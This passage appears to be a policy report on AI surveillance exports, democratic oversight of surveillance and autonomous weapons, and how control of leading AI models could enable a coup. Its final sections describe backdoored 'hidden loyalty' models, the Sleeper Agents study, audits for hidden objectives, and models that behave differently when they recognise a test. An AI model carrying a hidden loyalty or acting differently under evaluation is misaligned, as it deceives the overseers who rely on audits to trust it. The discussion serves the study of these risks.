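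The timing of imports suggests that autocracies and weak democracies buy Chinese surveillance AI to deal with unrest. They were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import it in years when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Their imports of Chinese weapons also rose with unrest, but Chinese investment in their roads and buildings did not. Mature democracies did not import more Chinese surveillance AI when they had unrest.

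The effects of the imports are much harder to establish. Anthropic claims that China's exports have helped autocrats stifle dissent and stay in power. Beraja and colleagues found that elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They do not conclude that the technology caused this. A ruler who wants tighter control may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time.

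Autocracies and weak democracies that bought surveillance AI from the United States during unrest had a decline of about the same size, although that estimate is less certain. If the technology does harm, it probably does so regardless of who sells it. But Chinese companies matter more because they sell more of it to such governments.

The economists also counted how many of these countries later became stable democracies. One of the 21 that imported the most Chinese AI during unrest did, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five.

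Buyers also have suppliers outside China. The autocracies and weak democracies in the data averaged 8.5 deals each, 5.5 of them with countries other than China and the United States. German and Israeli companies were among the exporters. A government that could no longer buy from China could therefore have bought elsewhere, though perhaps at a higher price or with fewer of the features it wanted.

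All these deals predate ChatGPT. Ryan and colleagues report that China wants to use its systems for monitoring minority languages in countries along the Belt and Road, its network of foreign infrastructure projects. No study has measured exports of surveillance tools built on language models. Such exports may be harder to count, because a foreign police force can download a Chinese open-weight model without signing a contract.

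### Does the state need its own frontier developer?

Police can carry out extensive surveillance even if their country has no frontier AI developer. The autocracies in the trade data imported what they needed, and countries with no domestic investment in AI were especially likely to buy from China. The authorities in Xinjiang used systems far simpler than today's models. The social media monitoring tool that OpenAI described in February 2025 appeared to run on an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

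A shortage of chips is unlikely to prevent basic surveillance either. A small model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations to process one token. An H100 chip can perform nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second, and at 40 per cent of that rate it could process about 25,000 tokens a second. Seven such chips could then process the messages of 10 million people, and about 1,000 could process those of all 1.4 billion people in China. Longer instructions to the model might raise this to 10,000 chips, still less than half a per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute.

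Export controls can't stop China from screening its citizens' messages with small models, because it already has far more chips than it needs for that. This is a serious problem for Amodei's hope of denying China the chips for an AI-run police state.

The controls could still limit more demanding kinds of surveillance. Using a much stronger model, with 100 billion parameters active for each token, to review 20,000 tokens about every citizen every day would take about 160,000 H100s by the same method. That is about 6 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate. China could do this, but its companies and army could not then use those chips. Analysing live video from millions of cameras would take more chips. But the state could save most of this compute by reviewing only the people whom a smaller model had flagged.

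Stronger models would probably also make fewer mistakes, which could be their main benefit to a government that cares about accuracy. Such a government could, for example, find 1,000 organisers without alienating 100,000 other people, and would need fewer officers to check the list of suspects. The Xinjiang authorities seem to have cared much less about accuracy. A frontier model might therefore matter most to an authoritarian government that wants to repress its opponents without disturbing everyone else.

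Having developers under its own authority gives a state some advantages. OpenAI could close the accounts of the users it caught, and few police ministries would want to send their secret files to a foreign company. An open-weight model running on the ministry's own computers avoids both problems, but it may lack abilities the police want. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models cannot monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian or Korean effectively. The market for these languages is too small to attract developers, so the Chinese government is paying for specialised models and has begun testing some.

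In this case the state needs researchers who will build what it asks for, but they don't have to be the best in the world. An American company with better models would probably refuse the work, but a less capable laboratory in China can do it. The finished system could then also monitor Uyghurs and Tibetans abroad.

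## How far do democratic states limit their own use of AI for surveillance and force?

Democracies also use AI to watch people and choose military targets. The argument for a democratic lead assumes that they do so with more restraint than authoritarian states. Courts, legislatures and voters sometimes restrain them, mostly when the people affected are citizens and can find out what the government is doing. The limits are much weaker for foreigners, secret programmes and data that agencies buy.

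### How common AI surveillance is in democracies

For the best-known count, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), the political scientist Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace searched public sources on 176 countries and found AI surveillance in at least 75. He looked for facial recognition, smart policing, and "safe city" platforms that combine cameras and other sensors for the police. Fifty-one per cent of liberal democracies used such technology, compared with 37 per cent of closed autocracies and 41 per cent of the regimes in between. His 2022 update put the total at 97 of 179 countries.

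Feldstein's index counts the countries that use AI surveillance, but does not measure how much each one carries out or whether it is lawful. A democracy that uses facial recognition in one city counts the same as China. Liberal democracies also tend to be richer, so they can afford more technology. The figures therefore show that democracies use AI surveillance, but not whether they use it with restraint.

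### What American agencies buy

Apps and websites collect data on where people go and what they read, and brokers compile and sell it. The ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which includes the two civil liberties groups' brief supporting Anthropic, describes how the US government buys this data in bulk. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought location data from American smartphones, and its staff need only internal approval to search it. The NSA and other Pentagon bodies have bought records that can reveal which websites Americans visit. Engadget's *Don't be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* lists the Secret Service and the Internal Revenue Service among the other buyers.

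The Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2021 that its staff had searched the American location data five times in two and a half years. This use was modest, but the agency set its own limit on searches and could relax it without asking a court.

US immigration agencies have gone further. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved to buy a tool that tracks hundreds of millions of phones a day. It also agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose people to deport and check whether they have left. ICE agents can use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by pointing a phone at their faces. Customs and Border Protection uses software to analyse drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search.

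These systems affect citizens as well as immigrants, because an agency must scan everyone on a road to find the few drivers it wants. They also make mistakes, and the ACLU and CDT have counted at least 12 people whom American police wrongfully arrested after facial recognition misidentified them.

Sania and colleagues found that fragmented systems, which many bodies share, can go without oversight because no single body is responsible for the whole. They also found that centralised systems under security agencies often have no formal oversight.

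### What US law allows agencies to do with bulk data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so the police often need a warrant. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that this protection did not cover some records people had shared with a bank or telephone company. The court narrowed that exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) by requiring a warrant for seven days of location records from a phone company. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, it held that the police had also conducted a search when they obtained a suspect's location data from Google. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that *Chatrie* concerned only a few hours of data. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* concludes that the Fourth Amendment now protects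 against phone tracking of any length.

However, both rulings concern data that the government demanded. ZwillGen, a law firm, summarises *Chatrie* as requiring a warrant to compel a company to produce location data. An agency that buys the same data from a broker is not compelling anyone to produce it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has suggested that the seller can consent to the sale on its own. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what the government can demand from communications and computing services, but not what it can buy from brokers. *End-Running Warrants*, a legal analysis from before *Chatrie*, found that such purchases broke no statute and that courts had not yet ruled on whether they were constitutional. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* reports that a bipartisan bill to require warrants for these purchases has not become law.

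US law regulates how an agency gets data much more than what it infers from the data. Suppose an agency buys a year of location records, without names, for every phone in a city. An AI system can find where each phone is kept overnight, match the address to property records and identify the phone's owner. It can then add the owner's social media posts and browsing records, and list everyone who attends a certain mosque or went to a certain protest. The government's view is that none of these steps requires a warrant.

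The Pentagon's all-lawful-uses clause would therefore allow such analysis wherever officials consider it lawful. A court might disagree, because the reasoning in *Chatrie* rests partly on the danger of pervasive police surveillance, which is the same whether the government demands the data or buys it. But someone has to sue first, and ACLU and CDT explain that people rarely learn that an agency has watched them. They add that the government asks judges to dismiss lawsuits on the grounds that the plaintiffs can't prove surveillance or that the evidence is a state secret.

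### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The ACLU and CDT put the number of targets at nearly 300,000. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too, and FBI staff can search the database for that American's name without a warrant.

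The FBI has often broken its own rules on such searches. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* cites a 2022 court opinion that counted more than 278,000 improper searches, including some on protesters and on 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. A federal judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant, but let prosecutors keep the evidence.

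Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it did not stop. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that a special court, the FISA Court, authorises this surveillance for a year at a time, and that an authorisation remains valid if the law lapses. The current one runs until 17 March 2027.

The lapse is weak evidence of democratic restraint. According to Locke Step, House Democrats had refused to support any extension unless President Trump withdrew his choice of acting Director of National Intelligence, while 19 Republicans voted no because the bill did not require warrants. The new director, Jay Clayton, has testified that the lapse caused no substantial decline in the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

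Congress has not agreed on a replacement. In April the House passed a renewal until 2029 that would require an FBI lawyer's approval to search for Americans and make knowing violations a crime. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. Supporters of renewal now want to attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the defence authorisation bill. According to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), 27 groups oppose this and want a separate debate on warrants and data purchases. They argue that AI has made it much cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data.

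WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that in March 2026 the FISA Court objected to search filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the required approvals, justifications or records, but still approved another year of surveillance. The government had not published the ruling by the September deadline given in its own documents.

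FBI director Kash Patel says that more than 99 per cent of the bureau's searches follow the rules. But according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, the official count did not include searches made through the filters, so auditors could not check them. AI could make this problem worse. If an analyst asks a model to summarise a foreign target's contacts, the model may read and report on many Americans without anyone typing an American's name.

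### Should privacy depend on a contract?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, supported Anthropic against the Pentagon but objects to relying on companies for protection. In March 2026, it said that contract talks between technology companies and the government were deciding the state of people's privacy. Citizens do not elect a company's managers, who may drop a limit when they need the revenue. EFF repeated the point that September in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), arguing that Anthropic's court victory in California did little to fix Congress's larger failure to pass privacy safeguards.

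The Pentagon dispute supports this objection, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Amodei agrees with EFF on the principle. He said in an interview that limiting domestic surveillance is Congress's job.

The strongest argument for limiting government use of AI through company contracts is that Congress has not set those limits in law. The House passed a bill against government data purchases in 2024, but it did not pass the Senate. Until a law passes, one company's refusal can at least make the issue public, as Anthropic's did, but it cannot give citizens a right they can enforce in court.

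### The Israeli military and Microsoft

The clearest example of a company enforcing its own limits comes from Israel. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. People in the unit described the project's goal as "a million calls an hour". Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft data centres in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Intelligence sources said that officers used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arresting or blackmailing people in the West Bank.

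In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report it ordered a second review by outside lawyers. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

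Microsoft acted because of pressure from the press and its own employees, some of whom had protested for months. No Israeli court or legislature forced it to act. The measure also had a limited effect, because Microsoft could end only its own part in the surveillance. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

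### Spyware from democracies

Companies in democracies also sell spyware, which gives agencies access to phones that use encrypted apps. In a 2023 study for Carnegie, Feldstein and Brian Kot found that at least 74 governments, 44 of them autocracies and 30 democracies, had bought spyware or phone-extraction tools from companies since 2011. Of these governments, 56 had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it.

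The best-known commercial spyware is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, which can copy a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. NSO needs a licence from Israel's defence ministry to export it, so the government could have blocked sales to regimes that used it against journalists and dissidents. The United States restricted NSO's access to American technology in 2021, and in 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed certain security or human rights risks.

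American policy has since become less strict. In 2025 ICE revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel. Earlier that year, WhatsApp said that users of Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 people, including journalists. Paragon then ended its contracts with Italy, whose government admitted to monitoring activists but denied spying on a journalist. These companies could be sued and sanctioned because they were based in democracies, but autocrats still obtained their products.

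### Europe's exclusion for national security

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed AI law in any group of democracies. It limits police use of live facial recognition in public places to purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally requires approval from a judge or an independent authority. But Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a state agency or a private contractor.

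A domestic intelligence service can therefore use a face-matching system that would be illegal for the police. If the police start using the same system in burglary cases, the act applies to that use. The exclusion reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and governments largely decide what the term includes.

European agencies still have to follow national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that governments could not use national security as a general reason to make phone companies store everyone's data, except temporarily during a serious threat. That ruling concerned orders to companies, so it gives less protection when an agency collects the data itself. Under the current act, Europe has detailed rules for AI in policing but none specific to AI in espionage or war.

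### Rules on autonomous weapons

The United States does not ban fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main rule on them is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must normally review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before troops receive it, though some defensive systems are exempt. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

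The directive does not define "appropriate", so it could mean that a person approves each target, or only that a person chooses the area and hours in which a drone may attack by itself. The defence secretary can rewrite the directive without Congress's approval.

Congress may soon put parts of it into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version of the defence authorisation bill for the 2027 fiscal year that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The committee's text would:

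- require a way for operators to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control;
- make the Pentagon keep records of how a system selects targets;
- write the directive's review process into law and set standards for testing;
- create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These are real limits, and the committee's Republican majority accepted a text based largely on a Democratic bill. But the committee wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and it left out a proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The text is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival Democratic bills. It also relies heavily on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

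The Israeli system Lavender, one of the six that Sania and colleagues compared, shows a gap in rules that cover only autonomous weapons. *+972 Magazine* reported in April 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts checked each target independently. If the report is right, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a human made every decision, but those decisions often involved very little human judgment.

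### Where the defence bill stands

The House passed its own version in July 2026. The full Senate never voted on the committee's text, because Democrats objected to the level of spending and to the war with Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that staff began to reconcile the two bills in September. It considers enactment likely but notes doubts about whether Trump would sign a compromise.

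Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and take control on 3 January 2027. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some lawmakers fear the defence bill could fail for the first time in decades. On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, started the process for a vote on a larger bill that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026) reports that the parties were still negotiating.

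If the defence bill fails, the AI rules could still pass later. Senator Jack Reed co-wrote the bill on which the rules are based, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) names him as next in line to chair the Senate committee.

### Who counts as protected

Many of these limits apply only to "Americans" or "US persons", a category that covers citizens and permanent residents. Anthropic's prohibition covered mass surveillance of Americans, as does the term OpenAI added to its contract. The warrant requirement that reformers want for Section 702 would protect Americans whose messages are in the database, but not the foreigners they communicated with. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen against an American search of his homes in Mexico.

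A French teacher's messages have much weaker protection against the NSA than an American teacher's. A 2022 executive order requires American agencies to limit foreign surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and lets Europeans complain to a review body in the Justice Department. But a president can revoke the order, and the complainant never learns whether any surveillance took place.

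Democracies can protect the rights of foreigners as well as citizens. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that German basic rights also protect foreigners abroad from the country's intelligence service, and parliament had to rewrite the law governing the service. In a 2025 case about the US government's efforts to deport pro-Palestinian students and academics, Judge William Young ruled in Massachusetts that foreigners lawfully in the United States have the same right to free speech as citizens.

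This gap matters for the claim that an American lead serves democracies in general. Citizens of allied countries would be subject to the surveillance power of a US government they cannot vote out. Palestinians in the occupied territories are in a worse position, since they cannot vote in Israeli national elections and Israel also controls much of their daily lives.

### When exposure stops an abuse

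The public knows about these abuses because reporters, judges and legislators were free to reveal them, although exposure does not always stop the abuses. In China, nobody could have published the equivalent of the FISA Court's count of improper searches, let alone campaigned on it.

| Practice | Who exposed or challenged it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| NSA collection of Americans' call records | Edward Snowden's leak in 2013, then a federal appeals court | Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015 |
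| Polish agencies' use of Pegasus | Researchers, the press and, in 2023, voters | A new government disclosed 578 targets and opened prosecutions |
| Police demands for phone location data | A defendant, in the Supreme Court | The police need a warrant |
| FBI searches of Section 702 data | The FISA Court | Recorded searches fell sharply, but filters allowed unrecorded ones |
| Unit 8200's storage of phone calls | Leaks and the press | Microsoft withdrew some services, and the unit moved the data |
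| Government purchases of Americans' data | The press and senators | The purchases continue |

The call records, the Polish case and *Chatrie* support the reply, because in each, citizens could use courts or elections against their own government. The spying in Poland had stopped by 2022, before the election, but the election made officials answer for it. The FBI case gives partial support. The Israeli case and the data purchases give little, because the surveillance continued after it became public.

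Even when democratic states have curbed surveillance, the curbs have taken years. The NSA had collected Americans' call records for most of a decade before Snowden revealed it, which he could do only because he worked with the agency's systems. If AI takes over more of an agency's analysis, fewer people will see what the agency does and be able to leak it.

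## Could control of the leading models be used to seize power in a democracy?

Armies, police forces and ministries depend on people who may refuse to cooperate, as Snowden did at the NSA. A president, general or company that controlled very capable AI might need far fewer of these people. Leading in AI could therefore make a democracy easier to overthrow from within.

### How reluctant soldiers helped to stop a coup

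A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. In a self-coup, the leader already holds office and tries to escape its legal limits.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops and police to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional power to end it. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him by phone to break down the doors and drag the legislators out. Yoon denied this, and the soldiers did not drag any legislators out. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the command that guards the capital, testified that he had told an approaching unit not to cross the bridge leading to the assembly. At about 1 a.m. all 190 legislators inside voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

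The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later. It found that the assembly had been able to act quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Few of them openly disobeyed, but they moved slowly enough for the vote to take place.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most soldiers want to avoid fighting each other during a coup, so they back whichever side they expect to win. A fairly small force that is certain to obey could therefore decide the outcome if it takes key buildings before anyone else moves.

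### What AI could change

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could seize power without human supporters. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview that begins with how coups work without AI.

The most direct danger is that leaders replace people with AI that obeys them. An army with armed drones still relies on people to launch, repair and guard them. If AI did most of this work and one leader had final authority over the AI, an order could reach the weapons without passing through anyone like Colonel Cho. AI could replace tax inspectors, police analysts and prosecutors' staff in the same way. The leader wouldn't have to hide any of this, because they could justify each replacement as a way to save money.

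A developer, or an employee with enough access, could also give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to behave normally until some condition was met and then serve a particular person. An army or ministry might install the model without knowing about the loyalty. If the model later helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. A plotter who could influence the training would not need authority over the army.

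Exclusive access to the leading models would help a small group seize power even if the models had no special loyalty to that group. Suppose a few officials or executives had a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design, and enough chips to run a million copies. They would have more skilled labour than most governments, and no employee would be able to object. They could use the copies to gain influence gradually until they were strong enough to take power.

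### Who could attempt it

A head of government already commands the armed forces, can dismiss officials who object, and can often claim that an order is lawful. An AI that openly obeyed such a leader would be enough, without any secret loyalty built into it. The leader might not need an armed takeover either. Nancy Bermeo argued in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that open coups have become rarer, while elected leaders more often weaken the checks on their power one at a time. AI could help them do this by searching every opposition donor's tax returns for mistakes, checking civil servants' messages for disloyalty, and doing the work of those who resign in protest.

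Military officers have weapons but no legal claim to govern, and in the past they have had to win over other units to stage a coup. If AI ran the forces, a few officers who administered the command system might be able to change whose orders it accepted. Armed forces could guard against this as they guard nuclear weapons, by requiring two people to act together and reserving final authority for the president. But concentrating control in the president's hands would make a self-coup easier.

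A developer's executives have no army or legal authority, but they decide what goes into a model's training and can use the model before anyone outside the company. Their employees are the main check on them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees used their power to restore an executive rather than restrain one, but the episode showed that the company could not do without them. A developer whose models did most of its research could ignore such a threat.

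Executives would still have to use their models to gain physical power before the police arrived. They would have a better chance if the armed forces already relied on their models, or if they worked with a head of government who needed their help.

### If AI becomes far more capable

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be able to defeat any foreign army. If so, whoever controlled it could also use it to defeat the American army, police and courts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this expectation of overwhelming power the "dominance doctrine" and notes that a state that won the race to superintelligence might not remain stable internally.

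*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that an American victory in a race to superintelligence would probably not preserve liberal democracy. Aschenbrenner trusts that the framers of the US Constitution provided enough protection, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that any constitutional limit could hold against a power as great as superintelligence. If none could, they argue, the best possible result would be "enlightened despotism". Even if superintelligence could be compatible with democracy, they expect that a government in a race would build it quickly, in secret and without consulting the public.

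The Manhattan Project is some evidence that a democracy can survive a secret government project to build a powerful technology. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret and at great speed, Congress put the technology under a civilian commission in 1946, and American democracy survived. But the precedent is weaker evidence about AI, because a president can't use an atomic bomb to read citizens' messages or replace disobedient police officers.

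In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate problem from takeover by AI itself. Their main concern is speed. They estimate that the best models are improving as if the computing power used to train them grew more than 30-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. Like Aschenbrenner, they expect AI to compress a century of progress into less than a decade. Courts and legislatures would not speed up to match, which they compare to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

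The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon illustrates how rapid technological progress could outpace the courts. The D.C. Circuit ruled 200 days after Anthropic sued. If progress were ten times faster than it is now, technology would advance as much in those 200 days as it currently does in five and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore argue that any agreement to share power has to come before progress accelerates.

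All this depends on capabilities that don't exist yet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated control alone does not prove that a catastrophe will follow. A critic also has to explain how someone would abuse that control and why the usual corrections would fail.

### Which steps are already possible

| Step | Possible in late 2026? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Give a few people early access to a new model | Yes | Rules on who else gets it |
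| Make a model favour its owner in obvious ways | Yes | Users notice |
| Search officials' and opponents' records for disloyalty | Largely | Courts, privacy laws and leaks |
| Give a model a hidden loyalty | In simple experiments | Audits, and doubts about whether it will work |
| Run an army or police force without people | No | Too few robots, and people to maintain them |
| Design weapons that defeat a national army | No | Models are not capable enough |

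Short periods of exclusive access are already normal. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it had given 150 more partner organisations access to Mythos, according to Fortune (2026). The same day, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. The order asks developers to give the government a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

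The government did not publish the voluntary framework for implementing the order. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups objected in September to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access. A month of priority access to today's models would not let anyone overthrow a government, but a month would be a much larger advantage if models improved ten times faster.

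Two incidents at xAI also show how easily someone can change a model's behaviour. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. Two months later, users found that a new version sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. Neither case was part of a plot, and users noticed both quickly.

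A model's loyalty can be much better hidden. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A coup would require a much more flexible loyalty that worked in situations the plotter hadn't foreseen.

The plotter would also have trouble checking that the model was loyal to him. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) explains, developers can reward a model for what it does but largely don't know why it does it, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Someone who handed an army to such a model would be betting that its apparent loyalty was real. That risk might deter some plotters, but coup leaders are not always cautious.

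The steps possible today mostly help a head of government weaken democratic checks gradually. They require AI that exists or nearly does, and courts and legislators who fail to object. An army of obedient machines would make a sudden coup much easier, but no country has one.

### Do rival developers make a coup harder?

A country with several competing developers is better protected against any one of them. An executive who secretly made his company's model loyal to him would control only the agencies that used it, and a rival's model might detect the plot. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

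Competition between developers is much less useful against a head of government, who has legal authority over all of them. It may even help the leader, because only one capable developer needs to agree, as OpenAI did when Anthropic refused.

Rivalry between domestic AI companies might also disappear. If automated research lets the leading country pull away from others, as Anthropic expects, it could let the leading company pull away from its domestic competitors too. A company six months ahead of its competitors in California could then become as dominant within the United States as the United States would be over other countries.

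MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democracies, and keeping the best models available to many parties within and between countries. An American president could not give orders to a data centre in Japan. The proposal conflicts with the White House's goal of American dominance, and most of the world's AI compute is already in the United States.

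### Will today's democracies still be democracies?

A democracy that builds a capability may no longer be a democracy by the time the capability is ready to use. In V-Dem's ratings, Hungary went from a liberal democracy to an electoral autocracy within a decade, and the United States dropped a category in 2025.

*How Democracies Prevail* (2021), by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, uses V-Dem's data to study democracies since 1900. Most democracies in most years did not begin to decline, but once a substantial decline had begun, only about one in five avoided breakdown. Strong judicial limits on the executive made breakdown less likely. This is a bad sign for the United States, where checks on the executive have weakened.

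*When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), also by V-Dem researchers, gives more reason for hope. It finds that countries reversed 73 per cent of democratic declines over the past 30 years, including some where democracy had already broken down. Most of these reversals restored or improved the earlier level of democracy. The Democrats' victory in November shows that American elections can still change who controls Congress.

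Democratic recovery depends on people whom AI might replace. Voters must be able to organise, judges must rule against the government, and officials must accept the results. If a ruler could use AI to prevent all three, the historical rate of recovery would be little help in predicting whether the country would recover.

The risk also depends on how long the lead lasts. Suppose a democracy has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year. The risk is about 5 per cent over five years, but 26 per cent over 30. Advocates of a temporary advantage during a few decisive years are therefore assuming much less about democratic stability than advocates of a permanent one. Amodei's "eternal 1991" would require American democracy, or democracy in the coalition's other members, to survive every future election.

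### Models that refuse unlawful orders

Developers could train models to refuse the orders that a decent soldier would refuse. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. It instructs Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers Claude models for general access, and Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models, the kind an army is most likely to use, do not fully fit it.

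Armed forces have good reasons to want reliable obedience. People could die if an air defence system paused to check whether firing was legal, and an enemy could try to make it refuse by feeding it false information. Under American military law, soldiers are also expected to presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal.

South Korea's self-coup shows how hard that judgement can be. A model in Colonel Cho's position would have had a formal declaration of martial law from an elected president, and the court took four months to find it unconstitutional. A model that obeys when it is unsure would have helped Yoon, but one that refuses could leave an army unable to act in a real emergency.

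The choice is easier if the rule depends on the target. A model could follow orders against foreign forces, require approval from a judge or the legislature before acting against people at home, and refuse to act against the legislature at all. Most military operations would be unaffected. The rule would not prevent every abuse, since American presidents have broad legal power to deploy troops at home in an insurrection, but a president would need someone else's approval to use the model against people at home.

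Even a well-designed AI refusal to join a coup is useless if the government can remove it. Under the US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, a Pentagon steering committee is studying ways to override AI and must report by 31 January 2027. Officers need to be able to stop a malfunctioning drone, but they might use the same controls to cancel a drone's refusal. The law may also discourage developers from building in such refusals, because doing so could risk exclusion from government work under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic. A statute that required these refusals would solve this problem.

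### Shared access and audits

Davidson and his co-authors also want developers to share their best models with several independent bodies. A legislature with its own copy could check the executive's claims, search new regulations for hidden transfers of power, and respond as quickly as the president's staff. Courts could use one to decide cases faster. Neither would gain military force, so this would help more against a gradual takeover than a sudden one.

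Wider access has its own risks, because a model that can find serious software flaws becomes more dangerous as more people can use it, and each extra copy is another target for thieves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the opposite danger, that a society afraid of misuse may restrict AI to a few trusted people and so make it easier for a totalitarian government to entrench itself. Giving legislators and judges access adds much less risk than a public release would, because they are a small group whom a developer can vet.

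Audits could find hidden loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only put questions to the model and had no access to its weights or training data. Auditors therefore need much more access than an ordinary customer has. A developer that had planted a loyalty could also give them false training records, which Marks and colleagues did not do.

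Newer models are harder to audit because they can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently when they do. An audit also covers only one set of weights, so if the army later retrains the model, someone has to audit it again.

### The White House accord

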